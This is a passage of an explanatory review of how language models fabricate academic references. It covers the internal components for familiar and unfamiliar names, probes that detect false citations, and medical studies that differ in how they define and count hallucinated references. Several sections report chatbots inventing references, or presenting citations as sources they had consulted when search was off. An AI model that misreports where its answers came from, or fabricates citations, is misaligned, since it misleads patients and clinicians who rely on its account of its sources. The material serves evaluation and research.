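Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, far more than it normally did. It could even make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. These changes were about twice the size of the hidden state, so they show what the components can do more than their normal role. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

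In the same study, Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a name, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. A model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still give the wrong answer when asked directly.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a similar mechanism. Researchers traced which internal components influenced its answers and found a group that promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot…". These components are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, but a familiar name activates other components that suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the components for familiar names, the model said Batkin played an apparently random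 sport, or in some cases chess.

The mechanism can go wrong with references. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it could not name one with confidence.

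Karpathy's name activated some of the components for familiar names, though less strongly than Jordan's. This seems to have been enough to suppress the "can't answer" group, even though the model had no reliable memory of a paper by Karpathy. Once the model had started to answer, a famous paper from the same field was a likely continuation. When the researchers weakened the familiar-name components enough, the model declined to answer.

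A model's familiarity with an author is a poor guide to whether it can recall that author's papers. But the tracing covers only part of the computation. Activating the "unknown name" components did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Most requests for references name a topic instead of a person, and the experiments do not show whether a familiar topic, such as shoulder surgery, suppresses the "can't answer" components in the same way.

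### Reading errors from hidden states

Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's hidden states whether a reference is false. Chen and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with a separate probe for each of five fields. They ran the finished references back through the model, and trained and tested the probes on different topics. The probes reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92.

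A probe trained on one field of a reference, such as the author list, was almost useless on the others, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.59. This model seems to have no single signal that marks a whole reference as false. A wrong author list and a wrong year produce different signals, so a system that relied on probes would need one for each field.

Chen and colleagues also identified a small set of the network's neurons linked to errors in each field. Amplifying these neurons increased errors and suppressing them reduced errors, while switching off random neurons brought no such improvement. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, since a probe can detect a pattern that doesn't affect what the model writes.

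Still, a probe can succeed without detecting anything like a failed memory. Naser trained a classifier only on features of the citation text, such as the number of authors and the length of the title. It reached an AUC of 0.876, and an average of 0.834 on models that it had not seen in training. False citations tended to list fewer authors, rarely included "et al." and had slightly more recent years. Hidden states contain this kind of information too. In Qwen, the probe for the year worked best at the second of 64 layers and got worse from there, which suggests that it partly learned which years are risky. Running both methods on the same references would show how much of the probes' success comes from such features. The existing AUCs for the classifier and the probes do not show this, because they come from different models and topics.

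Probes trained on a wider range of errors may generalise better. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that flag invented names, dates and citations token by token as models with up to 70 billion parameters write. The probes were trained on labels that came from web searches. They clearly outperformed methods based on the model's uncertainty and also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which were not in their training data.

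A probe trained to detect one kind of falsehood may not detect another. Naboulsi cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which a probe trained to detect intentionally misleading answers did not work on models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Developers who want to catch false references should probably train the probe on references.

### Citations of documents the model has been given

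When a model works from retrieved documents, it can cite a real document that does not support its claim. Checking for familiar names helps little here, because every document exists. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs of such citations in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The models wrote reports from up to 15 documents and marked their claims with source numbers. A larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the claim, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of two people on a sample of 100.

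The method depends on how each layer updates the hidden state:

new state = old state + a + f

The update *a* comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier text, including the documents. The update *f* comes from the feed-forward network, which is where much of what the model learned in training seems to be stored. Dassen and colleagues calculate four scores at the token with the source number:

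- how similar the token's final state is to the parts of the documents that attention focused on
- how much attention goes to the very first token of the text, which models seem to use when combining information
- the length of *f*, as a measure of how strongly stored knowledge affects the state
- the cosine of the angle between *a* and *f*, which is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed

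The best classifier using the four scores reached an AUC of 0.715 for the smaller model and 0.737 for the larger one. For the larger model, it caught 69% of the unsupported citations. Only a third of the citations it flagged were unsupported, though that is higher than the roughly 19% among all of that model's citations. A much simpler measure, based on the probability the model assigned to its own tokens, had an AUC of 0.670. Having the model rate whether its own output was true did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.481.

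In both models, *f* was larger for correct citations. This counts against the simple view that models cite wrongly because stored knowledge overrides the documents. Dassen and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge often helps confirm what a document says.

They also argue that the signs of a correct citation change with model size. In the smaller model, *a* and *f* were more closely aligned for correct citations. In the larger model, their best classifier relied on components where the alignment was lower for correct citations, but the other two classifiers they tried showed higher alignment, as in the smaller model. With only 107 unsupported citations from the larger model and 93 from the smaller one, the reversal could easily come from the choice of classifier and components rather than model size.

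## How medical studies define and count hallucinated references

Most medical researchers who study hallucinated references test commercial chatbots through a website, without seeing the model's hidden states. They ask for references, look each one up and report the percentage that fail. That percentage depends on both what they count as a failure and the denominator they use.

### The usual procedure

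Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, followed the procedure in full. They tested three chatbots on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as strokes and brain injuries. A specialist chose ten topics, and for each one the researchers gave every chatbot the same prompt in a new session with search switched off. They asked for exactly ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later and told the chatbot not to invent any.

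This produced 300 references. Two specialists looked up each one in PubMed, Google Scholar and Crossref and tried its DOI. They worked separately and did not know which chatbot had written which reference. Each reference got a score from 0 to 3:

- 0 for a fully accurate reference
- 1 for a minor error, such as a typo in an author's name
- 2 for a major error, such as the wrong journal or year
- 3 for a reference to a work that does not exist

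The raters then settled their disagreements by discussion. Seifi and Seyfi count any score above 0 as a hallucination and only a score of 3 as a fabrication, so 55.0% of the 300 references count as hallucinated and 28.3% as fabricated.

Researchers usually measure how well two raters agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of references on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Seifi and Seyfi's raters agreed on 286 of the 300 references, or 95.3%. Two people who each labeled 55% of the references as hallucinated at random would agree 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. Kappa is then (0.953 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or 0.91, which matches the paper's figure.

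A lower kappa can be a sign that the rule is unclear. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a person's labels with a language model's on 521 details of references and got a kappa of 0.67. Two ambiguities caused 66 of the 102 disagreements. One was whether a preprint's DOI is wrong if the paper later came out in conference proceedings. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because both raters will call a real paper fabricated if it is missing from every database they search.

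Many studies use only one rater. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026), one public health nursing specialist checked all the references. Other studies use two raters for only part of the work.

### A worked case: shoulder surgery in 2023

The false tranexamic acid titles come from a study by Chelli and colleagues. They had two reviewers choose the material but report no agreement figure for the reference checks. They tested the July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, so their percentages are out of date. Researchers still use their method, and several later medical studies use their definition.

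A systematic review tries to find every study that meets a set of stated criteria. Chelli and colleagues searched PubMed for 2020 systematic reviews of randomised trials on the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons around the shoulder joint. They found 11, which together cited 109 papers. They gave each chatbot the inclusion criteria of each review, asked for matching trials, and compared the answers with the review's reference list.

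The three chatbots returned 362 references, of which 184 (51%) were hallucinated. The paper's headline total of 471 also includes the 109 references from the original reviews, so using it as the denominator would lower the overall hallucination rate to 39%.

Chelli and colleagues called a reference hallucinated if at least two of three details were wrong: the title, the first author and the year. They also calculated three standard measures of a search:

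- Precision is the share of the chatbot's references that are in the original review.
- Recall is the share of the review's papers that the chatbot found.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| References given | 139 | 119 | 104 |
| Hallucinated | 55 (39.6%) | 34 (28.6%) | 95 (91.4%) |
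| Not hallucinated, but not in the review | 71 | 69 | 9 |
| In the review | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Papers in the reviews that the chatbot missed | 96 | 93 | 109 |
| Precision | 9.4% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Recall | 11.9% | 14.7% | 0% |
| F1 | 10.5% | 14.0% | 0% |

For GPT-4, precision is 16/119, or 0.134, and recall is 16/109, or 0.147. F1 is 2 × 0.134 × 0.147 / (0.134 + 0.147), or 0.14. The paper gives recall as 13.7%, based on 15 papers found instead of 16, but its table lists 16 found and 93 missed, and its F1 of 14% requires 16.

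Low precision does not necessarily mean a high hallucination rate, because a chatbot that cited only real papers would still have a precision of zero if none of them were in the reviews. Of the 103 GPT-4 references that were not in the reviews, 34 were hallucinated. The other 69 were real papers, many of which did not meet the criteria. Of all 85 real references GPT-4 gave, only 42 were randomised trials, and 19 were systematic reviews or meta-analyses, despite an instruction in the prompt to exclude these.

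The rule of two errors out of three is strict in some cases and lenient in others. A reference with the exact title of a real paper but the wrong first author and year counts as hallucinated, although a reader could find the paper in seconds. Rao and Callison-Burch object that the rule mixes damaged references with invented ones, and Chelli and colleagues do call GPT-3.5's hallucinated references "nonexisting" in their discussion. A reference with a false DOI and invented co-authors is not counted as hallucinated if the title, first author and year are right.

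The rule is also hard to apply to a paper that does not exist, because there is no correct author or year to compare with. If a model makes up a title and attributes it to a surgeon who published something similar that year, a rater who compares the reference with the surgeon's real paper will find only one error, the title. In the scabies study, Uçar and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a reference as hallucinated if it does not exist or if two of the three details are wrong.

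### The Reference Hallucination Score

Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, gave each reference points for its errors. A yes-or-no rule can count a reference with two small errors the same as an invented paper. The researchers consulted two librarians and 23 physicians about which items to include and how important each one was. Errors in the title, journal, authors and DOI add two points each. Errors in the publication date and web link add one point each, as does a lack of relevance to the prompt, for a maximum of 11.

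The scoring is strict within each item. One misspelled co-author name carries a two-point penalty, the same as an entirely false list of authors, and a missing DOI carries the same penalty as a wrong one. A reference counts as irrelevant if the prompt's keywords are not in its title, abstract or keyword list.

Aljamaan and colleagues asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts. They looked up each DOI in PubMed, then tried the title, authors and other details, and turned to Google Scholar if PubMed had nothing. Bard answered none of the prompts. The other five chatbots differed widely:

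| Chatbot | References given | Wrong title | Wrong authors | Wrong DOI | Not relevant | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 100 | 82 | 89 | 89 | 77 | 11 |
| Bing | 70 | 46 | 65 | 53 | 50 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 95 | 41 | 74 | 73 | 63 | 7 |
| Elicit | 100 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 58 | 1 |
| SciSpace | 100 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 60 | 1 |

A median score of 11 means that at least half of a chatbot's references failed every item. Elicit and SciSpace, which look up research papers before answering, got every title and author list right. Most of their references still failed on relevance, which added a point, so their median of 1 has little to do with hallucination in the usual sense.

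A total score also doesn't show which errors a reference has. A score of 4 could mean a real paper cited with a missing DOI and one misspelled author, which is a minor problem, or a real paper cited with the wrong title and journal, which could make it very hard to find. Only scores near the maximum clearly indicate a fabricated reference, because an invented paper fails on everything except perhaps relevance.

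Seifi and Seyfi based their 0-to-3 scale on this score. Their scale is less detailed, but readers can see the number of fabricated references directly from it.

### The conjunctivitis formula

Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025), in *AI in conjunctivitis research*, used a broader definition:

hallucination rate = fake or inaccurate references / total references × 100

Hasnain and colleagues say they took their method from Chelli and colleagues, who in one sentence describe the hallucination rate as covering references that are "irrelevant, incorrect, or unsupported by the available literature". But Chelli and colleagues counted references as hallucinated when they had two of the three errors. Hasnain and colleagues repeated the loose description and left out this rule.

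They did not apply their own formula. They asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for 30 references each on conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye. ChatGPT gave 15 and DeepSeek gave 30. The results table lists two fake references for each, or 13% for ChatGPT and 7% for DeepSeek. The text mentions other errors in ChatGPT's list, including incomplete author lists and wrong volume and issue numbers. References with these errors should count as inaccurate under the formula, but the paper does not report how many there were. DeepSeek gave only titles, so its list could not contain errors in authors, volumes or issue numbers.

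Hasnain and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek is more reliable, but the evidence is very weak. Each chatbot invented two references, and the rates differ only because DeepSeek listed 30 references and ChatGPT listed 15. If the four invented references were distributed at random among all 45, at least two would fall in ChatGPT's list about 41% of the time.

### Ten references under three rules

Suppose a chatbot gives ten references. Two are perfect, five cite real papers but contain various errors, and three cite works that do not exist. The table applies three rules to them. The narrowest counts only the nonexistent works, the next is the scabies study's version of Chelli and colleagues' rule, and the broadest is the conjunctivitis formula as written. The last column gives the Reference Hallucination Score, assuming that every link to a real paper works and that all ten references contain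 the right keywords.

| References | What is wrong | Does not exist | Does not exist, or two of three wrong | Fake or inaccurate | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | no | no | no | 0 |
| 1 | DOI opens another paper | no | no | yes | 2 |
| 1 | One co-author missing | no | no | yes | 2 |
| 1 | Year | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 1 | First author and year | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 1 | Title and year | no | yes | yes | 3 |
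| 3 | No such paper | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| **Result** | | **30%** | **50%** | **80%** | **mean 4.1, median 2.5** |

This chatbot's hallucination rate is 30%, 50% or 80%, depending on which rule defines a hallucination. The median score of 2.5 makes the list look fairly good, even though three of the ten papers do not exist.

A study's hallucination rate can depend heavily on which errors count. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply one, accepting any real paper. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated references, 30.9% were real papers with a working identifier, 12.0% were real papers without one and 1.7% were refusals. The researchers then checked the journal, year and authors listed in the references with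 a working identifier. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field. The hallucination rate was 55% if only fabricated references count and 83% if any error counts.

### What to divide by

Some models decline to give a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in Topaz and colleagues' study, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. The 10.2% rate is more useful for estimating how often a request will produce a false reference, and the 21.3% rate for deciding whether to trust a reference the model has already given.

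Vague references cause a similar problem. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* examined advice on surgery for a condition in which a boy's urethra opens in the wrong place. Two reviewers put general mentions of a guideline, with no bibliographic details, in a separate category. None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations were fabricated, but 34 were vague and only three were fully verifiable. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 citations, or 33%, but its rate rises to 68% if the 20 vague mentions are excluded.

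Researchers also have to choose between a rate per reference and a rate per question. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbots about rosacea, a skin disease of the face. They looked up 298 references but reported rates only for individual questions. Claude gave references for six of the 20 questions, and one of these answers had a hallucination rate of 12.5%, presumably one reference in eight. One hallucinated reference among all 43 of Claude's would be a rate of 2.3%.

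In the scabies study, the same team compared the three chatbots only on the nine questions for which all of them gave references. The abstract highlights DeepSeek's higher hallucination rates, but Claude ranked worst in the statistical comparison. Because Claude gave no references for half the questions, the comparison is a poor measure of how often a patient would receive a false reference.

References in the same answer are not independent, because a model that knows little about a topic may invent most of the list. Treating every reference as a separate trial therefore usually makes a study's results look more precise than they are. To account for this, Seifi and Seyfi treated their 300 references as 30 groups of ten when they calculated the uncertainty in their comparisons between models. Topaz and colleagues similarly grouped responses by passage.

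### Prompts, search and repeated runs

The number of references requested limits the precision a model can achieve. Chelli and colleagues tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept whichever version returned more references. One of the original reviews included only three papers, and GPT-4 returned seven for it, so its precision could not have exceeded 43%. Requesting more papers than exist also makes a model more likely to pad the list.

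It is less clear whether longer lists have a higher hallucination rate in general. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on computer science references, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with the number of references requested. The topics were whole research areas with many real papers, so the result may not apply to a narrow clinical question.

Search settings can affect the rate of hallucinated references more than the definition does. In December 2025, Uçar and colleagues collected answers for the scabies and rosacea studies within a few days of each other, using the same follow-up request for sources. ChatGPT-5.2 had no hallucinated references on scabies, but in several of its rosacea answers, between 18.2% and 50.0% of references were hallucinated. The definition cannot explain the higher rosacea rates, because it was narrower and covered only references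 that Uçar and colleagues could not trace to any publication. They turned search off for the rosacea questions. For scabies, they kept the default settings and do not say whether the chatbot searched. Search may explain the difference, but the topics and questions also differed.

Most of these studies ask each question only once, although a model can give a different list every time. With ten references per topic, each hallucinated reference adds ten percentage points to that topic's rate. Overall rates may be steadier. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, each tool's hallucination rate stayed roughly the same when the researchers repeated the prompt in a short conversation. The references themselves may still differ between runs, and a single run cannot show which ones a model would repeat.

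Companies also update or replace chatbots before the results come out. Chelli and colleagues' paper appeared in May 2024, ten months after the release of the versions they tested. The rosacea answers were eight months old at publication. Users of a commercial website can't control its hidden instructions or sampling settings, so nobody can exactly repeat a test run there. Seifi and Seyfi accept this limitation because they wanted to test what clinicians use.

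### Papers that the databases miss

Small journals, older papers, book chapters and works in languages other than English are most likely to be missing from the databases. In the hypospadias study, the reviewers searched the Chinese database CNKI as well as PubMed, Crossref and Google Scholar, but they coded any article they could not retrieve as fabricated.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a model with web search rechecked 75 references that the automated comparison had classed as hallucinated, and eight turned out to be real. If one of the three untraceable papers in the example of ten references were real and correctly cited, the three rates would fall to 20%, 40% and 70%.

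Searching several databases helps researchers avoid counting real works as fabricated. Topaz and colleagues used OpenAlex to find 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature. When they accepted only PubMed identifiers as proof, the share of references with a working identifier fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. The fabrication rate did not change, because they still searched for titles in all four databases. Researchers who counted every reference missing from PubMed as fabricated would get a much higher rate from the same references.

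Automated checks also need a rule for titles that almost match. Xu and colleagues scored the similarity of two titles from 0 to 1 and treated a reference as invalid if its best match scored 0.9 or less, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. In real papers, 0.4% of citations scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those that models wrote. Topaz and colleagues used a similar threshold, but a person then reviewed every match, because two different papers can have nearly the same title.

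Databases can also list papers that do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a Google Scholar entry for a paper supposedly presented at a 2024 conference on computational linguistics. The listed authors had published no such paper there, and a search for similar titles found nothing. A rater who accepts a Google Scholar entry as proof would count that reference as real.

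## Experiments that ask models for medical references from memory

Doctors began checking ChatGPT's references within three months of its release in November 2022. Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to fake it*, asked it 20 questions based on recent articles in leading medical journals, following each with "Do you have references for this?" They had planned to have experts rate how relevant the references were, but they could not find the first six articles it cited, so they checked whether the references existed instead. Of 59 references, 41 (69%) were fabricated. Nearly all of the 59 named researchers or organisations with earlier work on the subject. The questions came from articles published in late 2022 and ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so the most obvious paper to cite could not have been in that data.

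In April 2023, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 30 short papers with references and PubMed identifiers for their study *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*. Of the 115 references, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were fully correct.

The same month, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same 42 essay topics, from e-cigarettes to Stonehenge. The essays contained 636 citations. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Because both models had the same prompts in the same week, this is good evidence that the newer model was better. GPT-4 did no better on book chapters, where both models fabricated 70% of citations, but there were only 33 of these.

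ChatGPT had no general web search at that time, so all of these references came from memory. It is often harder to tell whether the references in later studies did.

### Three mental disorders

In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o fabricates more references on less familiar subjects. They chose major depressive disorder, which is extensively studied, binge eating disorder, which is less studied, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance), which is the least studied of the three. For each disorder, they asked GPT-4o for a general review and a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 references.

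GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references it gave (19.9%). The fabrication rate was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
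| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 20 of 34, but the detailed results add up to 10.

The difference between depression and the other two disorders is large and fits the authors' expectation. The results for specialised requests are less clear. There are more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Yet the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder had a lower fabrication rate than the general review of the same disorder, and its real references were more accurate. A small literature is therefore not the whole explanation, because if it were, that specialised review should have been the worst of the six.

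Each fabrication rate in the table comes from a single answer, which is one reason for caution. The significance tests also treat the 176 references as independent, so the reported p-values are too low.

Linardon and colleagues do not say whether ChatGPT could search the web during the test. If it could, some of the real references may have come from search results, and the 19.9% rate would understate how often GPT-4o fabricates references from memory.

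### Neurocritical care

Seifi and Seyfi were much clearer about search, which they turned off. In March 2026, they asked each of three models, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, for ten references on each of ten topics.

The overall rates, 55.0% with some error and 28.3% fabricated, hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Fully accurate | Minor error | Major error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
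| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 13% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 31% | 25% | 17% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 27% | 7% | 16% | 50% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 had similar error rates when counting errors of any kind, but Grok-4 fabricated nearly twice as many references. Even that difference could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for the models giving references in lists of ten. DeepSeek-V3 did better than both, by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance.

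The results vary even more by topic. In each cell below, the first number is how many of the ten references had any error, and the second is how many were fabricated.

| Topic | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure in the skull that resists treatment | 9 / 7 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Delayed brain damage after a burst aneurysm | 9 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 9 / 9 |
| Monitoring the brain with several instruments | 10 / 6 | 2 / 0 | 10 / 9 |
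| Seizures that continue despite anaesthesia | 10 / 4 | 2 / 1 | 10 / 8 |
| Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest | 5 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 7 |
| Concentrated fluids to reduce brain swelling | 7 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 9 / 6 |
| Controlling body temperature | 2 / 0 | 4 / 2 | 6 / 4 |
| Reversing blood thinners after a brain bleed | 6 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 3 |
| Large strokes with dangerous swelling | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 3 |
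| Blood pressure after a brain bleed | 6 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 8 / 1 |

Seifi and Seyfi point out that the topics with few fabricated references tend to be ones that large, well-known trials have studied. Several trials with thousands of patients have examined blood pressure after a brain bleed, and only two of the 30 references on that topic were fabricated. No large randomised trials have examined monitoring the brain with several instruments, and half of the references on that topic were fabricated.

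Blood pressure also had a fairly high overall error rate, 17 of 30. The models seem to have cited real papers but often got their details wrong. A large literature may therefore reduce fabricated references more than inaccurate ones.

The first row doesn't fit this explanation, because Grok-4 gave ten perfect references on high pressure in the skull while GPT-5.3 fabricated seven. If the amount of literature determined the rate, the models should have agreed on which topics were hard. Seifi and Seyfi suggest that Grok-4's output may vary a lot from one answer to the next, but they can't tell because they ran each combination of model and topic only once. They also proposed the explanation about large trials after seeing the results, and describe it as exploratory.

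### Missing identifiers as a warning sign

Seifi and Seyfi also checked whether a missing identifier could help readers spot a fabricated reference. Across the three models, 54% of fabricated references had neither a DOI nor a PubMed identifier, compared with 26% of the rest. They interpret this as a sign that GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 leave out identifiers when less certain.

Part of the difference comes from combining the models' results, because DeepSeek-V3 rarely left out an identifier and rarely fabricated a reference. According to separate calculations from their figures for the other two models, GPT-5.3 omitted the identifier from 59% of its fabricated references and 36% of the others. Grok-4 omitted it from 60% and 48%, so a missing identifier is a much weaker sign of fabrication for that model.

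The raters marked the identifiers of three fabricated references as correct. By the study's own rule, a correct identifier leads to a real publication with the cited title and authors, so a reference that has one should not count as fabricated. The paper does not explain this inconsistency. Reclassifying the three references would change the fabrication rate by only one percentage point, but the inconsistency is an example of how hard these judgments can be, even for two specialists.

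### Rosacea

In the neurocritical care study, the models had to produce references from the start. Uçar and colleagues wanted to copy what patients do, so they asked the chatbot 20 questions about rosacea from Quora without mentioning sources. After it answered each one, they asked for full citations for "the specific external references used".

ChatGPT-5.2 produced 152 references, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 103, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 43. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. Hallucination rates for individual questions ranged from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek and from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT.

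Search was not enabled, so the chatbots had not used any external references, although the follow-up request implied that they had. An accurate response would have said so and perhaps suggested some relevant papers. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave references every time, as though they had consulted them. Claude's refusals were arguably the best answers in the study, although Claude got the lowest scores for the reliability and accuracy of its medical information. A real paper named after the fact can still be useful to a patient, even though the chatbot did not take its answer from that paper.

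DeepSeek did far worse here than in neurocritical care, at least on some questions. DeepSeek's website already offered version 3.2 in December 2025, so the "DeepSeek-V3" that Seifi and Seyfi tested three months later may have been much the same model. The studies differed in topic, prompt and number of references, any of which could explain the difference in results.

### What raises and lowers the rate

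In several of these studies, models seem to fabricate more references on subjects with less published work. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a fabrication rate of 66% for papers on healthcare disparities, compared with 36% for prevention and 34% for recent advances. Together with the results on mental disorders and neurocritical care, this fits the theory that models guess more when a fact rarely appears in the training data. The researchers could not count those appearances directly, so they used the size of the literature or their own knowledge of the field as a substitute.

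A more specific request can also leave a model with fewer papers that it remembers. The best evidence comes from limiting publication dates. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models 144 questions from six fields, including medicine, without giving them access to search. An automated check looked for each reference in two databases. With the basic prompt, which asked for five references, the check confirmed 38% of those from Claude Sonnet and 24% of those from GPT-4o. When the prompt also required papers from a set range of years, usually about five years ending in 2025, the figures fell to 12% and 2%.

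At most 2.6% of the models' references fell outside the date limit, but few of those within it belonged to papers that the check could find. Part of the date range may also fall after a model's training data ends, in which case the model could not have been trained on papers from that period. Seifi and Seyfi asked for papers from 2020 or later, which may have raised their rates too.

The confirmed share probably understates the true share of real references somewhat, because the check left between 36% and 61% of references unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. When Zhao and colleagues looked up 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained unclear. The effect of the date limit is far too large for this undercount to explain.

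Asking for a broad survey with eight references raised Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references from 38% to 48% but lowered Qwen 2.5-14B's from 9% to 2%. A broad request may help a model that remembers many papers, because it can choose the famous ones, but a model that remembers few has more references to supply.

Strict citation demands can have a similar effect. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often made unsupported claims about concepts. Relaxing the demand may therefore replace one kind of error with another that is harder to check. Thirty-six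 documents is a small sample for four systems and several kinds of instruction, and some references may not have come from memory, because products such as Copilot can search.

A strict prompt may lead a model to fabricate references. If the prompt requires ten recent papers with identifiers and the model can recall only four, it has to break the instruction or invent the other six. Telling it not to invent anything may not be enough, as Seifi and Seyfi gave that instruction and still got 85 fabricated references. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspected that asking for PubMed identifiers had made their results worse, but they didn't test a prompt without that request.

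More computation makes references slightly more reliable. Some models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much computation they do before answering. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors and abstract of 1,000 papers from many fields and asked it for 20 relevant references for each, without search. An automated check verified 78.3% of the references at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. References with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and the rest were possible matches.

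GPT-5.5 also produces a short summary of its reasoning. Mentions of uncertainty or checking details were more common in these summaries at high effort. But when Mobini and colleagues compared answers at the same effort setting, answers with more mentions of checking in their summaries did not consistently have more real references. The model had no database, so it could only check titles against its own memory.

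### When it is unclear whether a model searched

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a study involving orthopaedic guidelines, illustrates why search settings matter. Five medical students each asked the chatbot 70 questions and received 2,736 references in total. Only 7.1% of the references were fabricated, but just 49.3% were correct in every detail, and 8% of answers had a fully correct list.

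The fabrication rate is far below GPT-5.3's 27% in neurocritical care. But ChatGPT could choose when to search, and nobody recorded when it did, so the result describes what an ordinary user of the website might get and does not measure the model's memory. The definition of a fabricated reference was also unusually broad, because it included real studies that PubMed does not index.

Even with search, a model may pad a long list with fabricated references. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) reports no fabricated references in cardiology when the researchers asked for up to ten at a time. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh place in a list, and nine were on an emerging topic for which the researchers had requested 22 papers. This fits the suspicion that long lists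 are a problem mainly when there are few papers on the topic.

### Newer models

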